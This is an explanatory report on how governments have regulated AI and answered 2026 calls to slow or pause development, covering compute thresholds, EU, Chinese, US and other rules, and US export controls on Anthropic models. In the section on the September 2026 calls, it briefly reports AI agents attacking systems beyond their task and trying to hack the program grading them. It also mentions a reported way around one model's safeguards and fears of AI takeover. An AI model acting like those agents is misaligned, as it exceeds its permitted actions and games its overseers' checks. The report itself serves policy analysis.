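# How states respond to AI regulation and to proposals for a moratorium on AI development

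## What states are being asked to do, and what counts as evidence

AI regulation means binding government rules for artificial intelligence systems and the companies that develop them. A moratorium on AI development, or a pause, is an agreed halt to some defined kind of development until certain conditions are met. The European Union and parts of the United States have AI-specific rules in force. No binding moratorium exists anywhere, although calls to slow AI down multiplied in September 2026. Evidence about how governments would treat a moratorium therefore has to come from indirect sources, such as milder AI rules, bans on other technologies, arms treaties, mathematical models and opinion surveys. How relevant each source is depends on exactly what a state would be agreeing to and on how companies build AI.

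In international relations, a "state" is a country together with its national government, but Americans also use the word for places like California and Texas. Both levels of American government legislate on AI, so the two senses are easy to confuse, and "US states" is the safer term for the members of the federation.

### Training, compute and the frontier

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. To train a model, developers start with random weights, feed it enormous amounts of text and other data, and have computers adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the computing work that chips perform. The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such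 as an addition or multiplication.

A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). At that rate, one chip would take about 317 years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand chips at full speed would take twelve days. Developers therefore train large models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of chips or more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run on its list in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

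Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the class without changing. Legislators need a criterion they can write into a statute, and many have chosen compute, because a model's performance improves fairly predictably as training compute rises. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies or training is banned. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, and that its developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but a later order revoked it.

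A fixed threshold for training compute becomes outdated as frontier models grow. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training runs go from 10^25 FLOP to fifty times that amount in about two and a half years, and a rule that once covered only a few of the largest models starts to cover ordinary products. A developer can also stay under the threshold by training a smaller model and letting it work longer on each answer, by sampling many attempts or reasoning at greater length. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. The European threshold does not count inference compute. Ansari still regards training thresholds as a useful first screen, which seems right, but a moratorium that counted only training compute would still let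 developers increase capability through inference.

Regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States have relied on developers' own compute figures, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking them. Companies do not always track the exact total, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that a developer could attribute part of it to other models or to waste. When Epoch AI tried to list every model above 10^25 FLOP, it had to estimate the compute of some from test scores because their developers had published too little.

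### From promises to an international halt

A promise is the weakest thing a state can ask for. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a signatory that drops out breaks no law.

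Disclosure duties are the mildest measure with legal force. A developer must publish its safety procedures and the tests it runs, and report critical incidents, but it may still release any model it chooses. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is one such law.

Under mandatory testing, a developer can't choose whether outsiders examine its model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that would speed up the other three. Amodei knows the subject, but he also has an interest in the details of such a law because it would bind his company.

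Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission to release a model. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry American passengers, and Amodei uses that agency as his model for a power to block dangerous releases. US Senate negotiators were working on something similar in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft also included a duty of care for AI companies.

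Compute thresholds are hard to rank by strength because every measure on the list can use one. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only determines who owes certain duties. A similar threshold used as a cap on training would be much stricter. A cap that rose on a schedule would slow AI progress without stopping it, an approach called pacing.

A national pause stops development in one country. In the first week of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Congress could do that by itself, but only for developers subject to American law.

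An international moratorium binds several states. Ansari summarises one proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, which would build much of the agreement into hardware, with FLOP caps, licences that work offline, and chip registries. Any such agreement needs verification, which is how the parties check on one another, and enforcement, which is how they respond to a party that breaks the agreement or an outsider that undermines it.

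The strictest measures in this range depend more on what other states do than the mildest ones. A state that passes a disclosure law learns something about its own developers whatever its neighbours do, but if it halts those developers, it gets much of the benefit only if its rivals halt too. If they carry on, it has fallen behind and may still face the danger it feared. A long list of AI laws would therefore be weaker evidence that a state is ready for a moratorium than it looks.

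### What makes AI development governable

Software is usually hard to control, since anyone with a laptop can write it and copying it is free. Frontier AI is partly an exception because it needs so much hardware. Ansari gives three properties that make compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms: it is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; it is excludable, because a government can deny someone chips; and it is quantifiable in FLOP. The supply chain is also very narrow. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on collective control of AI, restates a 2024 argument that a handful of firms control the design of advanced chips, their fabrication and the critical equipment upstream. The United States already uses this concentration: since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its controls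 extend to the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML.

Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not capture every owner. The companies that train the best models only partly overlap with this group. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. It also estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together use probably less than half of the world's AI compute. A regulator who watched only those developers would therefore probably miss more than half of the compute that could, in principle, train a rival model. Watching the five big owners would cover more of it, and all five are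 American companies, so the US government has leverage over them that other governments lack.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study, treats chips as a strong point of control but acknowledges that the types of compute used in AI development could change.

### What works against control

The most obvious obstacle is that AI is valuable to governments. Amodei expects powerful AI to become the dominant source of military and economic strength for any nation, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing World War II marines. Officials who believe this would have conflicting motives, because such a powerful technology is frightening in their own country's laboratories and more frightening in an adversary's. Amodei wants binding safety rules at home and a coalition of democracies that denies chips to its adversaries abroad.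 The same tension appears in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 executive order in which Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and then acknowledged that advanced AI raises new national security considerations.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes this more acute. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site is a poor measure of a country, but if the national gap is anything like that wide, China could see a halt as a way to lock in an American lead, while the United States could fear that a secret Chinese programme would erase it.

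Some developers publish their models' weights, which creates a separate difficulty because anyone with a copy can run or modify the model without permission. A moratorium could stop further releases, but existing copies would remain usable. Ansari reports the argument that capable open models have made control through a few large cloud companies partly obsolete.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips, and that any compute that escapes an agreement becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a hidden cluster with a hundredth of the compute behind today's best model could match that model in between six and seven years. If the halving takes six months, it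 could do so in a little more than three years. The hidden project would have to keep up with the best algorithms, which a halt on open research might make harder. But states that distrust each other would have reason to race on research that inspectors cannot see, and Carlsmith concludes that this could limit how long any halt lasts.

### A "moratorium" on laws, and "super intelligence"

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states from a budget bill, as Reuters reported in *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). The press called the ban an AI moratorium, but it would have stopped US states from regulating AI and let AI development continue, so the vote is no evidence of how senators would treat a pause. Lawyers call a federal bar on US states' laws preemption. It was proposed again in a June 2026 draft, which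 Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and in the Senate draft of that September, which would override US states' AI laws while giving the federal government the power to block models.

The term "superintelligence" has also recently become ambiguous. In ordinary technical usage it means AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, and Sanders uses it in this sense when he asks for a ban. But on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella notes that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. A federal paper on "super intelligence" may therefore be about a chatbot or a film recommender. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump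 orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and some federal departments use both terms on the same page.

### Will a state act, how fast, and will it keep its word?

Predictions about a moratorium tend to treat these questions as one, but they can have different answers. For example, President Biden's executive order imposed reporting duties in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, which is fast for a government. Those duties had been revoked by January 2025. The revocation broke no promise to another country, but a foreign government considering an agreement with the United States would have reason to take it into account.

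How quickly states act is a separate question, because AI keeps advancing while legislators deliberate. Amodei complains that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses. He also thought, by mid-2026, that visible risks and a public backlash had made policymakers unusually open to action, and Carlsmith allows that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. If they are right, states' slowness up to 2025 is a poor guide to what they will do next. But these are judgements, and the claim that things may suddenly change is hard to test until they do.

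The most direct evidence is on whether a state will act. It consists of the AI rules that governments have already adopted and what they did after the calls of September 2026. Surveys add what people say they would support, and statistical studies of how policies spread show whether states tend to follow one another. The main sources on how quickly states act are theories of sudden policy change and histories of regulation after disasters. These are biased because scholars are more likely to write about shocks that produced laws than about those that produced nothing. Crisis games, in which participants play governments under pressure, help a little, but the players don't face the real consequences of their decisions. There is no AI case that shows whether a state would keep its word, so the evidence has to come from compliance with other treaties, earlier pauses and bans on technologies,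 and formal models of rival states, whose results hold only as far as their assumptions do. Draft agreements specify what each party would have to do, but they don't show that anyone would sign. Technical studies of verification can establish whether inspectors would detect cheating, but not what the other parties would then be willing to do about it.

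## How states have regulated AI so far

Governments have regulated AI at very different speeds. The European Union took 37 months to pass its AI Act. Diplomats in Geneva discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing, in November 2026, to start developing rules. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent one company a letter, and within hours two of the world's most capable AI models went offline. None of these measures halts AI development, and governments have often backtracked.

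### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, before she became president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. No accident or scandal prompted the Act. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It barely covered large general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators added a chapter on these models, while France, Germany and Italy argued for lighter rules on them, partly to protect European start-ups. The member governments gave the Act final approval in May 2024.

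The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models that August, but companies with high-risk systems had until August 2026 to comply or, for AI built into products such as machinery, August 2027. By late 2025 the technical standards that those companies needed were not ready, and many European politicians had come to think the Act was hurting competitiveness. The Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. Parliament passed them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The member governments had agreed to them by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

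Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU delayed the Act's rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and its rules for systems inside regulated products until August 2028. The Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect in August 2026 as planned.

It is debatable whether this counts as loosening the law. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mostly bought time. The package was meant to lighten the load on business, but it also made the Act stricter in one respect by adding a new ban. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a research project on the Act, lists new restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material alongside the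 delays. Politicians had an obvious reason to act after a scandal in January 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on request.

The amendments took about seven months, a fifth as long as the Act itself. They were much smaller in scope, and legislators also had a deadline of August, when the high-risk duties would otherwise start to apply.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, can issue binding rules under existing laws without new legislation. It published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. Providers of generative AI services to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data and keep prohibited content out of the answers. Services that could sway public opinion must also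 undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulator's aim was to extend its existing control over content on websites and apps to chatbots, rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

China loosened its rules before adopting them. The April draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The July text requires them only to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempts research and products that the public can't use. Chinese companies and academics had criticised the draft, and the government wanted a domestic AI industry.

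Rules on labelling followed a similar schedule. The regulator published a draft in September 2024 and the final measures in March 2025, which took effect that September. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a label that people can notice and another in the file's metadata, and platforms have to check for them. Here too, officials built on a 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis" that already required labels for some synthetic media.

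China has been much slower with a general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Authoritarian governments can evidently be slow to pass broad laws too, and China's narrower measures probably came faster partly because the regulator already had the powers it needed.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

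Members of South Korea's National Assembly began proposing general AI bills in 2020. These lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024, and the next Assembly merged 19 new bills into the AI Basic Act. It passed the Act almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, despite the constitutional crisis set off by President Yoon's failed attempt at martial law three weeks earlier. Much of the Act promotes the industry. The rest requires labels on generative AI, extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and hiring, and risk management for models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

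The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government suspended fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, a negligible amount for a large developer.

In a white paper of March 2023, the British government rejected new AI legislation and told existing regulators to apply a set of principles to AI. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with their developers' consent. Labour won a large majority in July 2024 and promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models in its first legislative programme, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay partly to ministers' wish to stay in step with the Trump administration.

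### US states against Washington

Most AI legislation in the United States has come from the states. In California, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to shut them down and to submit to audits, and would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a milder successor. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require audits, and Anthropic endorsed it.

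As in California, industry's objections to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act influenced the governor rather than the legislature. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this provision, the bill's strongest, and brought the bill close to California's law. She signed it in December. The act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

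Technology companies argued that they could not work under 50 different sets of rules, and their allies in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed the ten-year ban on state regulation as part of its budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money to fit the Senate's budget rules. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitation, agreed to a five-year compromise with Cruz but dropped it a day later. She then helped lead the amendment that removed the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 in July, but preemption had more support than that vote suggests, because supporters of the ban, including Cruz, voted to remove it once they had lost.

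President Trump then tried to curb US states' AI laws without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025. National Law Review's *Trump’s December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025) quotes his reasoning that the United States was winning the AI race and needed "only One Rulebook" to stay ahead. A president can't repeal a state's law, so the order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the law firm Jenner & Block expected Colorado and California to be the main targets. Another law firm, Pillsbury, noted in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had already postponed that law once on its own.

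Despite the order, Hochul signed New York's law the following week. Supporters of preemption have also had to offer more in exchange for it. In 2025 they offered almost nothing, but the bipartisan draft of June 2026 and the Senate draft of that September both combined preemption with federal rules for AI. Congress has not enacted either draft or the far stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

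### From a voluntary framework to two withdrawn models

Trump signalled that he wanted lighter regulation of AI when he revoked President Biden's order, according to the law firm Linklaters. His administration changed its approach because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Officials drafted an order, and Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. He pulled back over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar order on 2 June.

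Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. These tests measure the dangerous capability directly, unlike the compute thresholds used in Europe, California and South Korea. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. A commentary in Just Security pointed out that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new law to create one, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him otherwise.

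On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's models. It sent the company a letter that barred all foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains how the department could act so quickly. American export controls cover technology as well as goods, and if a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats that as an export to the foreigner's home country. The department would normally have to propose a rule and invite comments, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access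 to an AI model.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter stopped people from using the models, but Anthropic could still train new ones.

The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find too. It also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year after a dispute over surveillance and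 autonomous weapons, so a grudge is another possible explanation, but the public evidence doesn't settle what prompted the letter.

The legal basis was questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a question to a model over the internet never receives its weights or code, and that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The letter also cited a provision on military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from every country. A legal technology company sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, after they had been in force for 18 days and before the courts had much chance to intervene.

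To get its models back online, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The June order had described roughly the same measures as voluntary.

### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement by its usual name, a de facto licensing system, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner had made the full argument that August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. In Conner's view, no single step created a licence, but together the steps gave the president control over the standards a model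 has to meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies had good reason to treat the administration's requests as orders.

OpenAI has behaved much like a licence applicant, waiting for government approval it didn't legally need. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked otherwise. The administration approved a broad release in early July.

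Conner works for a progressive think tank that is hostile to Trump, but the conclusion does not depend on that. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called the system involuntary licensing in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The system differs from ordinary licensing. An aircraft manufacturer can read the standards for a new plane and challenge a refusal in court. The administration finished its AI framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell exactly which models it covers. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reported that during the 30-day review the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. The framework covers closed models and, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), does not restrict open models once a developer has released them. It relies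 on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". That pressure can be very effective at home, but it can be useless abroad because, as one of Axios' sources remarked, Chinese developers do not care about the government's approval.

### Thirteen years in Geneva

Negotiations over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control, have moved slowly. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties agreed in 2013 to take up the subject and adopted non-binding principles in 2019. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by 2026.

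At the UN talks on "killer robots" that ended on 21 November 2026, around 100 countries supported legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel, all major arms producers, opposed them, according to Farge (2026) in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal sessions. The delegates agreed to develop rules within two years but did not settle whether they would be legally binding. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so any one country can block them, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

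Some observers want to move the talks to a forum without the consensus rule. That would probably produce a treaty sooner, but the countries that build the weapons are the ones that have been blocking a treaty, and they could stay out of it.

### Elapsed times

The table gives the time from the event that prompted each measure to its adoption, or from the first formal proposal if no event prompted it. For the export controls, it gives the time from the letter to the shutdown.

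| Measure | What prompted it | Elapsed time | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Commission's own programme; proposed April 2021 | 37 months | In force; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU: amendments to the AI Act | Approaching deadline and worries about competitiveness; proposed November 2025 | 7 months | In force |
| China: generative AI measures | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 7 months | In force; softened before adoption |
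| China: labelling rules | Spread of synthetic media; draft September 2024 | 6 months | In force since September 2025 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Industrial policy and concern about AI risks; first bills 2020 | About 4½ years | In force since January 2026; fines suspended |
| UK: law on the most powerful models | Election promise; in the government's programme from July 2024 | No bill after 17 months | No bill by the end of 2025; testing is voluntary |
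| US: Biden's executive order | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 11 months | Revoked January 2025 |
| California: SB 53 | Concern about catastrophic risk; SB 1047 introduced February 2024 | 20 months, including a veto | In force since January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Concern about catastrophic risk; introduced March 2025 | 9 months | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| US: order for a voluntary framework | Announcement of Mythos, April 2026 | About 2 months | In operation; framework unpublished |
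| US: export controls on two models | Reported way around Fable's safeguards, June 2026 | Hours | Lifted after 18 days |
| UN: rules on autonomous weapons | Concern about weapons without human control; on the agenda since 2013 | 13 years to agree to develop rules | No rules; text due by 2028 |

### What might explain the differences

Officials who already had legal powers moved fastest. China's internet regulator and the US Commerce Department used laws written for other purposes, without having to persuade a legislature. The American case suggests that existing powers can work even if they are poorly suited to the new use, provided that the target complies before a court rules.

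Decisions also take longer when more actors can block them. One department acted in hours, the EU's Parliament and 27 governments took three years, and 128 treaty parties are still in talks. But the absence of opponents able to block a law isn't enough to get one passed. Britain's government had a large majority and could have passed an AI law without much trouble, yet it didn't.

Industry's position seems to affect what a law contains more than whether it passes. California and New York both passed laws on frontier AI, in versions that developers could accept. Anthropic's conduct shows that a company can support a rule in general and still oppose a particular decision. Amodei had called for a federal power to block dangerous models only days before the letter arrived. The company then objected that the government had acted without a transparent process. That complaint is reasonable, but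 a developer would probably object to any order to withdraw its best product.

Rivalry with other countries has both held back and prompted AI regulation in the United States. Trump put off the May order for fear of losing ground to China, and he gave the same reason for attacking US states' laws. A few weeks later, his administration imposed the export controls because it worried that hostile foreigners would use an American model. Rivalry seems to favour measures that keep AI from other countries over measures that slow it at home, which is a bad sign for a moratorium. However, the United States has tried only a few measures of either kind.

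No measure in the table followed an AI disaster with many deaths, so we can't tell from this record what governments would do after one. ChatGPT, Mythos and the bypass of Fable's safeguards were new capabilities or scares, and the Grok images came closest to a public scandal.

The twelve cases in the table are too few to rank these factors, since five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. The cases also aren't independent, because ChatGPT prompted two of them, New York borrowed from California, and the same alarm led to both the export controls and the order that preceded them.

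The factors also tend to occur together, which makes their effects harder to separate. When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, it already had a legal power it could use, needed nobody else's consent, and was responding to a recent security scare. It was also worried about foreign adversaries and already in a dispute with the company. Nobody knows which of these conditions were necessary. In Geneva nearly all of them were reversed, so comparing the two cases can't show whether the consensus rule or the military value of the weapons did more to delay the talks. If Russia and the United States had wanted a treaty, the 128 parties might have agreed on one fairly quickly.

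Elapsed time also doesn't show how much each measure demands. A voluntary framework is easier to adopt than a binding one, and a ban that officials can lift after 18 days is easier to impose than a permanent one. The table leaves out most cases where a government examined AI and took no action, and any of the five factors may have been present in those cases too.

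## How states answered the 2026 calls to slow AI

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. Governments responded over the next three months, and their answers are the closest thing so far to a direct test of how states would treat a moratorium. The test is flawed because no government received a draft treaty, and the best-known proposal, made by the head of a company, was for slower progress rather than a halt.

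### A resignation and an essay

Around the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. The post had 170 million views within days, according to a copy in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within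 the next decade above 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

Three days later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

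Amodei had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

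Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, but stressed that progress would still be rapid. Governments were therefore hearing from people who wanted to keep building and were asking for much less than a moratorium.

### Four levels of agreement

Amodei listed four possible levels of agreement between rival governments in order of difficulty (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

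The easiest measure would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or helping users to produce them. A government would give up very little by accepting it. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to make such weapons by any method, so their new duty would be to stop AI from helping others do so.

Testing before release would be harder. Governments would have to agree on how to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, perhaps through a global standards body. They would also need a reason to trust each other's results. A developer could still train any model it liked, but might have to delay or change one that failed.

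Amodei next argues for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He says that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is helpful up to a point. A country with a hundred missiles can deter one with a hundred and ten, but if AI improves itself, a small lead could grow, and neither side would know in advance how small a lead must be to be harmless.

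The hardest level is full pacing, or even a pause, in which the participating governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. Amodei includes a pause in the list, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. A government that rejected his plan in September was therefore not rejecting a moratorium as such, although one that thought pacing would sacrifice too much would presumably think the same of a halt.

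### Washington's answer

On 13 September, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the alarm about things that "won't happen". He allowed for guardrails but gave no details.

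These two objections have different implications for a moratorium. If Trump's only worry were losing to China, he might accept a limit that bound China equally and that inspectors could check. If he thinks the dangers are imaginary, he would see even a perfectly verified agreement as a burden with no benefit.

Other officials were more open to action. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" and a meeting with industry leaders, though he shared Trump's worry about losing the lead to China. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said Congress should act so that the country could slow AI down. Superville and Tang point out that neither proposed concrete steps.

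David Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the company leaders that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to train their next models as fast as they can. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to slow down together. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

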